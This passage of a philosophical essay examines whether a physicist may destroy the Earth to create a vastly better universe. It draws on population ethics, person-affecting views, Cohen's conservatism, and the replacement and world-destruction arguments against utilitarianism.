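Survival may also provide little option value. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, considers this value neither clearly positive nor big. One reason for doubt is that future people may keep their options open and still choose badly, since survival gives them a chance to become wiser but doesn't guarantee that they will. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical dictator who learns what is morally valuable and doesn't care, or who avoids learning it so as not to have a change of heart.

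It proposes delaying irreversible decisions or improving how people make them, for example with a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, or treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. By that standard, the switch is about the worst possible procedure, because one person decides overnight and neither the people harmed by the decision nor those who live with the results can ever revise it.

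### Other people who could find out

The best reply to the argument from moral uncertainty is that the new universe would contain thinkers of its own. Suppose it has a billion civilisations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of becoming wise enough to discover what is valuable and act on it. About a thousand would succeed, and they would be scattered across a vast universe, so few disasters could threaten them all. Humanity is a single civilisation and might fail, so the trade greatly improves the odds if we only want somebody, somewhere, to recognise value and act on it.

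The new world's inhabitants would have to begin without our mathematics, our medicine, or what people here learned from slavery and war. By Bostrom's arithmetic, this loss is mostly a delay, and he thinks delays matter very little compared with the chance of eventual success. A utilitarian can regret the wasted effort and still regard it as a small part of the total loss.

A more serious problem is that the new thinkers would learn too late to do anything about the Earth. Suppose nothing can make up for ending humanity. If we discovered this, we could decide never to flip the switch. People in the new universe might discover the same general truth, but they would not know that we had existed and could not bring us back. When we are unsure whether a trade is acceptable, we should preserve the ability to refuse it once we know better. Only we have that ability, and we would lose it by flipping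 the switch.

This doesn't prove that the physicist should refuse. Someone might think the chance of such a truth is small, and a universe full of people who can work out everything else is worth the risk. Weighing moral theories by their probability also tends to favour the theory that assigns the largest values, as Beckstead and Thomas found. Bostrom's advice to preserve our ability to learn is much more cautious than this. It appeals to people who don't trust any of their present theories enough to stake everything on it, which the switch requires.

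### Five reasons to protect humanity

Ord argues that concern about existential risk doesn't depend on any one school of moral thought. He gives five foundations for it, based on the future, the present, the past, humanity's character and our place in the universe. All five count against an ordinary extinction, but they lead to different conclusions about trading humanity's future for a separate, better world.

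The future is the foundation that moves Ord most, and it also best supports the physicist. Ord argues that people matter equally wherever and whenever they live. If his wife fell ill at a conference in Kenya, he would be no less concerned than if she were at home in Oxford, and a stranger in Kenya matters as much as a stranger in Oxford. He thinks the same is true of distance in time. It's hard to see why people should matter less because they live in another universe.

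Ord could resist this by appealing to a distinction he drew in a 2020 interview about his book. He spoke of protecting humanity "or our rightful heirs", and said he didn't mean to include unrelated intelligent life that happened to arise after we died out. But he was explaining what he meant by "humanity", and his argument about distance seems to apply to those beings too. To exclude them from the argument as well, he would need to explain why being an heir matters.

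A simple difference is that reducing existential risk helps protect people alive today. A catastrophe this century would kill billions of people early, probably including the reader and people the reader loves. The switch would cause all of these deaths without helping any of the people who die.

Ord's argument from the past begins with the eighteenth-century political thinker Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Our ancestors began projects that no single generation could finish, such as understanding nature and building a just society. In the first century, Seneca predicted that people in later ages would discover things unknown in his own, and asked his contemporaries to be content with their share. When Ord told his parents that he could never repay them for raising him, they answered that children pass it on instead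 of repaying their parents.

By creating the new universe, the physicist would give its people the very large gift of existence, but would pass on nothing that our ancestors handed down to us. Ord also says that we should cherish and preserve some valuable things, such as languages, poems and temples. The switch would destroy all of them. It would also end any chance of putting right humanity's past wrongs, including genocide and the seizure of people's land. Damage to nature would go unrepaired too, because new forests on distant planets would not restore the ones we cut down.

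The fourth foundation treats humanity as a single agent with virtues and vices. Ord compares us to an adolescent. Our species is about 200,000 years old, and a typical species lasts about a million years. We have enough power to get into serious trouble but too little patience to consider the rest of our future. Neglecting existential risk shows a lack of prudence, patience and self-discipline. Risking the whole species on one night's decision would seem to show the same faults on a larger scale.

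Generosity is one virtue that might point the other way, but a person can't be generous with other people's lives. If everyone on Earth understood the choice and freely agreed to die so that a billion other worlds could live, many people would find this admirable, and it might be the most generous act in history. In Schwitzgebel's case, nobody but the physicist has agreed, and young children and animals couldn't agree even if asked.

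Finally, we might have cosmic significance. If we are the only beings in the universe who can tell right from wrong, then only we can shape it through moral choice. We may also be the only ones who can understand it, or protect life from natural disasters and spread it beyond the Earth. Someone who thinks it matters that moral agents exist, in whatever universe, could use this to defend the trade, since it would create a great many of them, but those who think we have a responsibility for this universe would see the trade as abandoning it. The argument from cosmic significance is strongest if we are alone in this universe, but then we should expect fewer moral agents in the other world too.

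So one foundation clearly supports the trade if taken by itself, one could support it on some readings, and the other three mostly count against it. Ord uses the five together to argue that prevention has broad support, but support for the trade is much narrower.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, warn against overstating the agreement behind work on existential risk. They accept that virtue and duties between generations give many moral views reason to care about extinction, but deny that these reasons support the stronger forms of longtermism. They also note that views which all care about the future may recommend quite different actions. They think the most influential approach relies heavily on total utilitarianism, and they cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism of any kind.

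The black hole case supports their warning. People with very different reasons for caring about humanity can work together to prevent pandemics without noticing that they disagree. If someone offered them the switch, those who care about the past or the living would refuse. Those who want as much value as possible, wherever it is, would struggle to explain why they shouldn't accept.

### What remains for a maximiser

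For someone who only maximises expected value, every difference described so far is a practical one. For example, preventing extinction also benefits people alive today, who would otherwise lose about 320 billion years of life. But even Bostrom's Earth-bound future contains 10¹⁸ years of life, so their share is less than a millionth of what is at stake in an ordinary extinction, and including it barely changes the total.

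The other differences are no more decisive for a maximiser. A maximiser follows moral constraints only because breaking them usually has bad effects. Being able to correct mistakes is valuable because we make them, but in the simplest version of the case the physicist makes none, since the switch will work and the new universe will be good. Duties to our ancestors count only if fulfilling them adds more value than the new universe would.

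A maximiser can still say that these differences are decisive in practice. No real physicist could know that the new universe would be good, and anyone who felt sure of it would more likely have made an error than found the one case where killing everybody was right. This is a sensible reason to distrust such plans, and a maximiser who acts on it will behave like everyone else in any situation that is likely to arise. But the reason weakens as the evidence improves, and it no longer applies by the end of the thought experiment, when the physicist has all the evidence anyone could ask for.

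## Can new lives elsewhere make up for the loss of humanity?

Flipping the switch might be wrong even if it led to a better outcome, because killing people might be wrong in itself. But the case for flipping it depends on the claim that the outcome would be better, which is open to doubt. To assess that claim, we need a population axiology, a theory of how to rank outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people.

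### Ten billion people or a trillion

Suppose ten billion people are just beginning lives with a well-being of 50 each, where a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Nobody will be born after them. Destroying the Earth would kill them before anything good or bad had happened to them, so each would end up with 0. It would also create a trillion people in another universe with a well-being of 40 each. The main theories compare the two outcomes as follows.

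| Theory | Earth spared | Earth destroyed | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 500 billion | 40 trillion | Destroyed |
| Average view, if nobody else ever lives | 50 | 39.6 | Spared |
| Average view, with 100 billion past lives at 10 | 13.6 | 36.9 | Destroyed |
| Critical-level view, with the level at 20 | 300 billion | 19.8 trillion | Destroyed |
| Person-affecting view, counting only people who exist anyway | 500 billion | 0 | Spared |

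On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. This view clearly favors the trade, because the new people have 80 times as much well-being as the people who die would have had. Past people and aliens don't affect the comparison, since they add the same amount to both outcomes. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off changes little. If we count the square root of each person's well-being, for example, the ratio rises from 80 to about 89.

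The new people don't need very good lives if there are enough of them. More than five trillion people with a well-being of 0.1 would also make up for the loss of the Earth. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Holden Karnofsky's *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good* describes a worse version, in which 10¹⁸ people suffer horribly but a vast number of others have mediocre lives. If there are enough of the others, the total view ranks this above 10¹⁸ people who all flourish. On this view, a new universe could contain enormous agony and still count as better than a flourishing Earth.

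The average view instead favors sparing the Earth if nobody else ever lives, because the new people are slightly worse off than the ones they replace. But the average covers everyone in history. If 100 billion people have already lived, with an average well-being of 10, the trade raises the average much more than sparing the Earth would. The harder our ancestors' lives were, the better the trade looks, even though we can't affect those lives.

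Life elsewhere matters in the same way. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen explains in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023) that the average view depends on the background population, meaning everyone whose life will be the same whatever we choose. If that population is large enough, destroying the Earth in our example is better whenever the population's average well-being is below 39.5. Most of the creatures that have ever lived on Earth were wild animals, and there are some reasons to fear that their lives were bad on average. If the average across a huge background population were −10, then on this view it would be better to destroy the Earth and create a trillion people at −5, whose lives would all be worse than nothing.

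Most population ethicists find this sort of implication extremely implausible, but it seems to fit how many other people compare populations. In experiments that Mogensen ran with Lucius Caviola and others, published in 2022, non-philosophers were shown concrete examples of possible populations. They tended to judge it good to add people with bad lives if this raised the average, even when the new lives were close to the worst suffering imaginable. But when asked in the abstract about creating people whose lives would be bad, though less bad than those of the people already there, participants gave a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), with 4 as neutral. They mildly disapproved of the general idea while judging particular cases in line with it. Their judgements about cases are therefore weak evidence for the average view, and an equally weak reason to reject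 the trade because the new people are slightly less happy than us.

On a critical-level view, we subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each life's welfare before adding them up. If the level is 20, a life with welfare 40 adds 20 to the total and a life with welfare 5 subtracts 15. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because adding people with barely good lives makes things worse. Past lives and aliens again cancel out of the comparison, and the trade is better as long as the critical level is below 39.5.

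However, a universe with people would also have animals, and few animals' lives reach a level of 20. If the new universe had just over a trillion animals with lives at level 1, each would subtract 19 from the total, cancelling the whole gain. Some defenders of critical levels propose a lower level for animals whose lives are less unified over time. But a large enough number of ants would then be better than any given number of flourishing humans, as Mogensen points out, so a physicist who accepted this proposal could give up the Earth for a universe of ants.

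### Making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Person-affecting views develop this idea. They hold that creating happy people is not in itself a reason to act, or is a much weaker reason than helping people who exist anyway. On the simplest version, the trade in our example loses 500 billion units of well-being and gains nothing, and no number of new people, whether a trillion or more, could make up for the loss.

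Two claims make this attractive. The first is that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for somebody. The second is that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, since someone who never exists can't be worse off. If the physicist leaves the switch alone, the people who would have lived in the new universe will never exist, so none of them will miss out.

Longtermists can't easily use this reply. It also removes most of what they think is at stake in human extinction, because our distant descendants don't exist yet either. Schwitzgebel says in *The Black Hole Objection to Longtermism and Consequentialism* that any strong application of Narveson's principle goes against the spirit of both views he attacks.

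His own position is a moderate version of the principle: we owe much more to people who already exist, but a happy universe would still be worth creating if doing so required no sacrifice. The second half is hard to deny. In *How to Create Immensely Valuable New Worlds by Donning Your Sunglasses* (2018), Schwitzgebel gives the natural reasoning for it. He imagines running a world from beginning to end, then adding up the good and subtracting the bad. If the total is positive, launching another world like it would seem to be good too. In *The Multiverse Theodicy Meets Population Ethics* (2023), Li and Saad tell a story in which God reasons this way, adding slightly worse universes each day until he has created all those worth creating. Someone who judges outcomes by average happiness could disagree, since adding a happy universe lowers the average if everyone else is happier. But this looks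 more like a fault in the average view than a reason not to create the universe.

The first half doesn't settle whether the trade is better until we say how much more the living count. In the small example, the trade is no longer better if a unit of well-being for an existing person counts more than 80 times as much as one for a new person. In Schwitzgebel's own case, the living would lose about 320 billion years of life, while the new universe would contain the equivalent of 10²⁷ years, on Bostrom's figures for the Earth's future. To make that trade worse, a year for someone alive now would have to count about three quadrillion times as much as a year for someone new. People don't usually mean anything like this by "much more", and a person who gave the living such priority would let almost anything happen to future generations to spare us a minor inconvenience.

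So if the moderate position only assigns extra weight to existing people, it doesn't show that the outcome would be worse. Schwitzgebel speaks of what we owe people, which could be a claim about our duties rather than about which outcome is better. Extra lives might also matter less as their number grows. In Karnofsky's dialogue between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian version of himself, the non-utilitarian suggests something like this when he says that an extra life is perhaps good, but that no number of them could take priority over the needs of the living. The utilitarian replies that once we count something as a benefit, enough of it can outweigh anything else. This is true if benefits simply add up, but the non-utilitarian denies that they do. He would need to put a limit on the value of new lives, which brings back the problems that Beckstead and Thomas found with such limits.

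### Problems with neutrality

Narveson's idea is harder to defend when some of the new people would be miserable. If existing can't be better for a person than never existing, it seemingly can't be worse either, so creating a universe full of tortured people would not be bad. Almost nobody accepts this, so most defenders adopt an asymmetry, on which creating miserable people is bad but creating happy people is neutral.

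If the good lives in humanity's future count for nothing, destroying the Earth in the black hole case could easily be an improvement. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen considers a future of at least 10¹⁶ human lives in which one newborn in 320,000 has infantile Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal condition that can make a child's short life not worth living. More than 30 billion children would have it. Destroying the Earth would kill eight billion people but prevent these terrible lives, along with many others that are bad for other reasons. Destroying the Earth to create the new universe would still be very bad, because the new universe would contain far more such lives than the Earth. The best option would then be to destroy the Earth and create nothing.

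Defenders usually avoid this by saying that a world with extra happy people is incomparable with the world without them, meaning it is neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good. We often think this about careers. Being a doctor may be neither better nor worse than being a lawyer, and a small pay rise for the lawyer wouldn't make law the better career. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) objects in *It's Good To Create Happy People* that incomparability normally arises when different kinds of good conflict, whereas the original idea was that nothing is at stake for someone who might never exist.

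Incomparability also weakens the case against the trade. The philosopher John Broome called this sort of neutrality "greedy", because the addition of happy people can swallow up changes that would otherwise be clearly good or bad. To see how this works, compare three outcomes:

1. *Earth alone*: ten billion people at 50.
2. *Both*: the same ten billion people at 50, and a trillion people elsewhere at 10.
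3. *The trade*: the ten billion people at 0, and the same trillion people elsewhere at 40.

*Both* is not worse than *Earth alone*, since it only adds people with good lives. The same people exist in *Both* and *The trade*, so nobody counts for less in that comparison because they might not have existed. In moving from *Both* to *The trade*, the first group loses 500 billion and the second gains 30 trillion, so *The trade* is better if we add up gains and losses. If *The trade* were worse than *Earth alone*, then *Both*, which is worse than *The trade*, would also be worse than *Earth alone*, which it isn't. So a person who accepts these steps can't say that the trade makes things worse.

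Tomi Francis has an argument with a similar structure and a stronger conclusion. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT (2024) in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, presents it with these numbers:

| | 100 existing people | Ten billion extra people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | do not exist |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

B seems better than A because it is better for everyone who already exists and the extra people are happy. C seems better than B because a hundred people lose one unit each while ten billion gain 59 each. So C is better than A. The only difference between them is that C has ten billion more happy people, so creating those people must be good.

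We can adapt Francis's argument to the trade by raising the ten billion people in *Both* from 50 to 51. *Both* is then better than *Earth alone*, and *The trade* is still better than *Both*, so *The trade* is better than *Earth alone*. But this is much less convincing than Francis's own example, because the losers there barely notice the change, while the losers in the trade lose their whole lives. Someone who doubts that smaller gains to many people can outweigh the loss of everything for others can deny that *The trade* is better than *Both* without rejecting Francis's argument.

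A person-affecting view can also resist the argument by making the ranking depend on which outcomes are available. If C is possible, B harms the ten billion extra people, since they could have had 100, and this might prevent B from being better than A. EJT finds it strange to call a life at 41 a harm or an injustice when everyone else has 41 too. Appealing to availability works better for the physicist, who can't bring about *Both*, because an unavailable outcome then plays no part in ranking the other two. The drawback is that one outcome could be worse than another today and not worse tomorrow, just because somebody had invented a third option.

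### Thornley's dilemma

Some defenders stop ranking outcomes and claim only that we are permitted, but not required, to create happy people. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues that this doesn't help. Suppose you must create either Amy, whose life would be barely good (welfare 1), or Bobby, whose life would be wonderful (welfare 100). You may create either on a narrow view, but you have to create Bobby on a wide view.

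To test narrow views, Thornley adds the option of creating both people at 10. There are then three possibilities:

- You may still create Amy alone at 1, although creating both would be better for her and would also give Bobby a good life.
- You may create both, although this leaves Bobby with 10 instead of 100 for the sake of a mediocre life for Amy.
- You may only create Bobby at 100, so adding an option that is itself wrong makes it wrong to create Amy, which was fine before.

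Thornley compares the last possibility to an old joke in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser chose apple pie over blueberry. When the waiter told him there was also cherry, he said in that case he would have the blueberry.

Wide views have trouble with choices made in stages. Suppose one lever creates Amy with welfare 1, and another prevents Bobby from existing with welfare 100. If the levers are tied together, pulling them is wrong on a wide view, because it creates Amy instead of Bobby. But if you can pull them separately, you first give Amy a good life and then only decline to create a happy person, which person-affecting views are supposed to allow. A defender must say that it matters whether the levers are tied together, that creating Amy was wrong, or that you must now create Bobby because of what you did earlier. On the last option, you would need to know how happy a friend's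 previous children are before advising them on whether to have another.

Defenders of narrow views can reply to the Morgenbesser comparison that when both people could live at 10, creating Amy alone at 1 harms her, because she could have been better off, which is why it becomes wrong. Thornley answers that switching to Bobby does nothing for Amy, who then never exists. That seems right, but a defender might still find a strange pattern of permissions easier to accept than a duty to create people. Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, claims to meet all four of Parfit's requirements for a satisfactory theory, including avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, offers another version, on which our reasons depend wholly on what we could say for or against an act from particular individuals' points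 of view.

Wide views like Meacham's first match each person with himself or herself across outcomes, then match as many of the remaining people as possible with someone else. In the black hole case, everyone now alive exists in both outcomes and would be worse off under the trade. But our unborn descendants would apparently have counterparts in the new universe. So a wide view might imply that new lives elsewhere can make up for the loss of future generations, but not for the loss of people now alive.

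Thornley also argues, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, that these views have fewer advantages than they seem to. Thornley imagines that a surgeon could split Anna's brain and put the halves into two copies of her body. Without the split, Anna's life has a welfare level of 80. With it, she has 70 beforehand, and each of the two resulting people has 100 afterwards. If those two people count as extra, a strict person-affecting view implies that we shouldn't split Anna, although splitting seems better for her. If they don't count as extra, the view faces its own Repugnant Conclusion, because splitting everyone into enough people with barely good lives would count as an improvement. Some defenders would answer that this is less repugnant, since each original person benefits.

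Another case in the same paper bears more directly on the physicist. Everyone now alive will have a wonderful life, but there will be no future generations unless one person scratches their finger, which hurts a little. On a strict person-affecting view, scratching the finger would be wrong however many wonderful lives depended on it, even if it would create a universe full of happy people. I think this is the most damaging objection to that view because it doesn't rely on unusual combinations of options. It supports Schwitzgebel's moderate position over Narveson's, but anyone who accepts that creating a universe would justify a scratch then has to explain how much harm it could justify.

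### Keeping what we have

The loss of humanity might be bad for reasons unrelated to total well-being. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a view he called conservatism, which has little to do with party politics. According to Mogensen, Cohen described it as "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value". On this view, valuable things matter for more than the amount of value they contain, so we have reason to oppose their destruction even when something better would replace them. Cohen thought everyone has this reason, unlike the reason someone might have to keep an old pencil sharpener because it is theirs.

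This fits the black hole case almost perfectly. The physicist could accept conservatism and still think that the new universe has value and that its people matter just as much. But conservatism favours existing things over possible ones, not humanity over everything else. Suppose the new universe had already existed for a billion years, and would be destroyed unless we sacrificed the Earth. A conservative would then have to weigh preserving a billion valuable civilisations against preserving one.

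Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which is closer to Cohen's idea, is that humanity has final value (it is valuable for its own sake) and we should respond to this value by sustaining humanity. Frick finds this value in our capacities for complex language, rational thought, art, science and moral reasoning, and in our sense of history. Cherishing or protecting something doesn't commit us to wanting more of it, so respect for humanity gives the physicist no reason to create a billion other civilisations.

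In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which disappears unless new trees replace those that die. Preserving humanity therefore requires creating people, whereas we can respect the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting to build more Sphinxes. But it matters where the new trees grow, because planting a much larger forest on another continent doesn't save the one we cut down.

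What counts as preserving humanity depends on what humanity is. Finneron-Burns rejects defining it as all living human beings, because if a virus removed everyone's ability to reason, our species would survive but most of what people care about would be gone. She also considers defining humanity by its abilities, achievements and flourishing. Humanity could then continue without any humans, and clever, artistic beings in another universe might be enough. She prefers a definition that includes human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. By that definition, humanity ends when the Earth does.

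She defends including human bodies by appealing to Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. It might not matter from the point of view of the universe which species makes scientific discoveries, but it can still matter to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with other humans.

### A world that has never heard of us

In his essay, Frick imagines human generations that follow one another but each start from nothing, with no idea that any earlier generation existed. Our species survives, he says, but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. The people of the new universe would be like one of these generations, except that they would not be human either. If much of our humanity is lost when our own descendants forget everything, very little of it can survive among people who aren't descended from us.

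Some of what we value might reappear in the new world. If the laws of physics were the same, its scientists would probably discover much of what we have, and the truths of mathematics would be the same anywhere. Its inhabitants might also develop justice and friendship. But these would be new instances of the same kinds of thing. Nobody would read our books, remember anyone who had lived here, or finish the projects we had left incomplete.

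The calculation is more complicated for people who care about great achievements but not about our history in particular. Mogensen discusses a principle from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, on which the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem is worth more than later ones, and repetitions eventually add nothing. If this applies across universes, much of what the new civilisations did would be worth little, because we had already done it and a billion of them would be repeating one another. Their art might be original, and they would presumably go further than we have. Still, it would be a mistake to multiply the value of our science by the number of civilisations that could do science.

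Samuel Scheffler gives a different reason to care about humanity's survival. He asks how we would react if we knew that we would live out our lives normally but the Earth would be destroyed soon afterwards. In a passage in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he argues that humanity's disappearance would be a greater threat than our own deaths to our ability to treat other things as mattering. In this sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own.

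A new universe probably wouldn't help much with this. A cancer researcher who expects humanity to end might lose interest in the work, and would hardly regain it on learning that another universe will one day have its own cancer researchers. Scheffler's argument therefore suggests that the people we want to outlive us are those who can continue what we started. But the harm he describes affects people who know what is coming. The black hole would destroy the Earth quickly, so almost nobody would have to live knowing that humanity had no future. The argument would matter more if the physicist announced the plan thirty years in advance.

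### How much can these reasons outweigh?

Mogensen doubts that conservatism could make humanity's survival desirable if the future would contain more suffering than happiness, because Cohen wanted to preserve things that are valuable on the whole, and didn't think unjust social arrangements deserved this. In the black hole case we assume that humanity's future is good, so this limit doesn't help the physicist. The difficulty for conservatism is how large the new world would be.

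Suppose humanity's survival has a value of H on top of the well-being in our future, X. The trade makes the outcome worse only if X + H is greater than a billion X, so H would have to be almost a billion times as valuable as all the well-being in humanity's future. Strangely, it would then be worth making the whole human future joyless to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million, since that reduction would be worth about 10X. Frick would certainly resist this, because he thinks we should want humanity to flourish and not just to "grimly soldier on". But if H is much smaller, a billion X outweighs the loss.

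One could also argue that our history and the happiness of strangers are too different to compare. This is a better use of incomparability than the one above, because the two sides involve different kinds of good. But incomparable options normally become comparable when one improves enough. Bentham's Bulldog points out that if two jobs are incomparable and one becomes vastly better, it is then the better job. A defender of humanity would have to say that no amount of improvement could be enough, which is possible but much harder to believe about a billion civilisations than about one or two.

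Public opinion doesn't settle how large H should be. Participants in the study by Schubert and colleagues cared a great deal about how good the future would be, but the scenarios described only futures for humanity, never a better one for somebody else. We can't tell from the results whether people wanted a wonderful future to exist or wanted humanity to have it. Participants in the study by Coleman and colleagues emphasized the loss of human progress, which suggests the second, though they also cared about duties to future generations.

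Perhaps these reasons don't depend on the value of the outcome. Toby Handfield argues, in a paper about how our species should end, that the most important reasons for prolonging it are partial, because they come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks the impartial reasons will probably favour ending the species eventually, leaving our descendants with a difficult and possibly tragic conflict between the two. Similarly, a mother could admit that it would be better, impartially, to save five strangers than her own child, and still have a powerful reason to save her child.

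Something similar may be true of the black hole case. It is hard to deny that a good universe a billion times as large would be impartially better, unless we accept a strict person-affecting view or give humanity's survival extraordinary weight. But nobody has to judge the outcome only impartially, and the people who would have to die for it have some of the strongest reasons to take other considerations into account.

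## If the outcome were better, would killing everyone be permitted?

A consequentialist who agrees that flipping the switch would lead to a better outcome must also agree that it would be right. Non-consequentialists can accept the first claim and reject the second. Philosophers have argued about this step from "better" to "right" since the 1950s, using cases that don't involve black holes, and they began with a theory that gives happiness no weight.

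### From destroying the world to replacing it

Karl Popper proposed that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering, not the greatest happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart replied by imagining a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is bound to reduce suffering. A negative utilitarian, who cares only about minimising suffering, would have to say the ruler has a duty to use it, though Smart thought we would all call doing so wicked.

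Popper also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny, and killing everyone seems to break both rules. Smart answered that we should resist tyranny because of the misery it causes in the long run, and that no such misery could follow if a "benevolent world-exploder" killed everyone. The same difficulty arises with the physicist's broken promises.

Smart thought ordinary utilitarianism did better, because on that view the happiness that the weapon would prevent counts against using it. But this defence works only if nothing replaces the lost happiness. Jamieson (1984), in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, described a replacement argument that had helped to turn many philosophers against total utilitarianism. It holds that a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people, who would otherwise never have lived, take their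 place. If the ruler's weapon also created enough happy people, Smart's reason for condemning its use would instead favour using it.

The objection to negative utilitarianism remained famous, while philosophers hardly mentioned the replacement argument for decades. Simon Knutsson's *The World Destruction Argument*, which he first posted in 2017 and published in 2019, put the two side by side. He traces the older objection back to 1955, when Ingemar Hedenius raised it in Swedish against his own theory, on which no amount of good can make up for certain evils. Knutsson then gives two cases that count against traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight:

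- *Suboptimal Earth*: an agent has the power to wipe out humanity, or every creature here that can feel, and to put other beings in its place. These might be genetically modified organisms, brains in vats or machines with feelings. The future would then contain more well-being, though perhaps only slightly more.
- *Suboptimal Paradise*: life on Earth has become so good that nobody suffers any more. An agent could still kill all the inhabitants and create others whose total well-being would be higher, though again the difference might be slight.

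Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right in both cases. Knutsson allows the new beings in *Suboptimal Earth* to come into existence "on Earth or elsewhere", so the black hole case, where they come into existence in another universe, is almost an example of it.

Knutsson's cases differ from Schwitzgebel's mainly in the size of the gain, which can be as small as you like in Knutsson's. If the replacements would enjoy just one more pleasant afternoon in total than we would have, utilitarianism still implies that killing everyone is better. This makes his cases harder for a utilitarian to accept than Schwitzgebel's, in which the gain is large enough to tempt some people. A utilitarian also can't say that we recoil from Knutsson's cases only because we can't imagine a billion civilisations, since the gain doesn't have to be that large.

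Schwitzgebel's case is a problem for more theories than Knutsson's. Someone who gives killing a very large but finite negative weight can reject killing everyone for the small gains in Knutsson's case, but has to explain why a gain of a billion Earths wouldn't justify it.

Knutsson concludes that traditional utilitarians can't cite the destruction of the world as a reason to prefer their theory to negative utilitarianism, because their theory has equally bad implications. The black hole case supports him. The new universe would presumably contain far more suffering than the Earth's future, so negative utilitarianism implies that the physicist should leave the switch alone, whereas traditional utilitarianism favours flipping it. If the switch destroyed the Earth and created nothing, each theory would imply the opposite, at least if the Earth's future contains more happiness than suffering.

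### How utilitarians have replied

Utilitarians developed most of their replies for smaller cases, such as a doctor who could kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. The boldest reply is to accept the conclusion and argue that the killing is less objectionable than it looks. For example, a utilitarian might describe how wise and happy our successors would be, as Torbjörn Tännsjö has done, though apparently without violence in mind.

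Knutsson responds that the killings people find easiest to accept all prevent something bad. His examples are ending the life of a badly injured animal, a police officer shooting someone who is about to seriously harm others, and killing in war to prevent more violence. Creating more happy beings does not seem to him a good enough reason for such a serious act.

He has an unusual reason to think so, which is that he doesn't believe positive well-being exists. He reports that even his major accomplishments have mostly brought him relief, not a feeling he would call better than neutral. But his point about killing doesn't depend on this. Most people think happiness is real and good, and would still be appalled if a couple killed a neighbour to get the money to raise another child.

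Another reply is that the situation will never arise. Knutsson discusses several reasons why killing everyone is unlikely to be the best option in practice. One is that utilitarians gain more by compromising with people who have other values than by fighting them. Another is that, on some theories of rational choice, our decisions are evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do. If we are willing to destroy a world that others value, we should expect some of those agents to destroy things that we value.

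For the black hole case, a better reason is that none of the physics proposals for making a universe requires sacrificing the Earth. Still, showing that a situation is unlikely doesn't change what the theory implies about it. Knutsson adds that negative utilitarians can also reply that, if only realistic cases count, it is unfair to test their theory with a weapon that painlessly kills everyone.

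R. M. Hare thought the right act is the one with the best results, but that people usually get better results by following firm rules and developing good character than by calculating. On this view, a good person would be strongly disposed never to kill everyone, and a physicist with that disposition would refuse to flip the switch.

Knutsson's main answer is that the act itself would still be right. If flipping the switch would have the best results, the theory implies that a physicist who refuses acts wrongly, even if the refusal comes from an admirable character. He also doubts that everyone should have the same dispositions. It might be best for at least some people, such as a president or a dictator, to be prepared to kill everyone when vast amounts of well-being are at stake. Someone in charge of a machine that makes universes is an obvious candidate. If utilitarians should ever calculate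 the consequences of an act, they should surely do so when the stakes are this high.

### Changing what counts as good

Peter Singer tried to avoid the replacement argument by changing what utilitarians count. He believed that animals without self-awareness are replaceable, meaning that it can be permissible to kill one painlessly if another with at least as good a life takes its place. He wanted to deny that persons are replaceable. As a preference utilitarian, he thought we should satisfy preferences, and most persons strongly prefer to go on living.

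The legal philosopher Herbert Hart was not convinced, and asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh the desire to live, the preferences of newly created people can't outweigh it too. Singer answered that creating a desire and then satisfying it gains nothing, like running up a debt and paying it off. For example, we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water.

McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that this answer fails. If satisfying a desire only prevents something bad, then satisfied desires can never make a life positively good, while frustrated ones make it worse. Having children would seem to be wrong, because every child will have some frustrated desires. Singer tried to avoid this by saying that happiness has separate value and can make up for the frustration. But then the happiness of enough new people can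 also make up for frustrating somebody's desire to live. To protect persons completely, Singer would have to say that no amount of happiness can outweigh a frustrated desire, and then it would be wrong to have children after all.

Some utilitarians have tried to avoid permitting such killing by looking at how replacement happens. On a farm, killing one animal and breeding another are separate acts. *Against Animal Replaceability* argues that the new animal's life is then a consequence of the whole sequence of acts and not of the killing, so it can't justify the killing. This argument might help with *Suboptimal Earth* if the killer has to build the replacements separately, but it doesn't help with the black hole case, where a single process destroys the Earth and creates the new universe.

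A consequentialist could also count rights violations among the bad things in an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* entry mentions this idea, which Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights". The physicist would violate eight billion people's right to life, but a universe with a billion civilisations would contain many more murders than that, and also many more people whose rights everyone respected.

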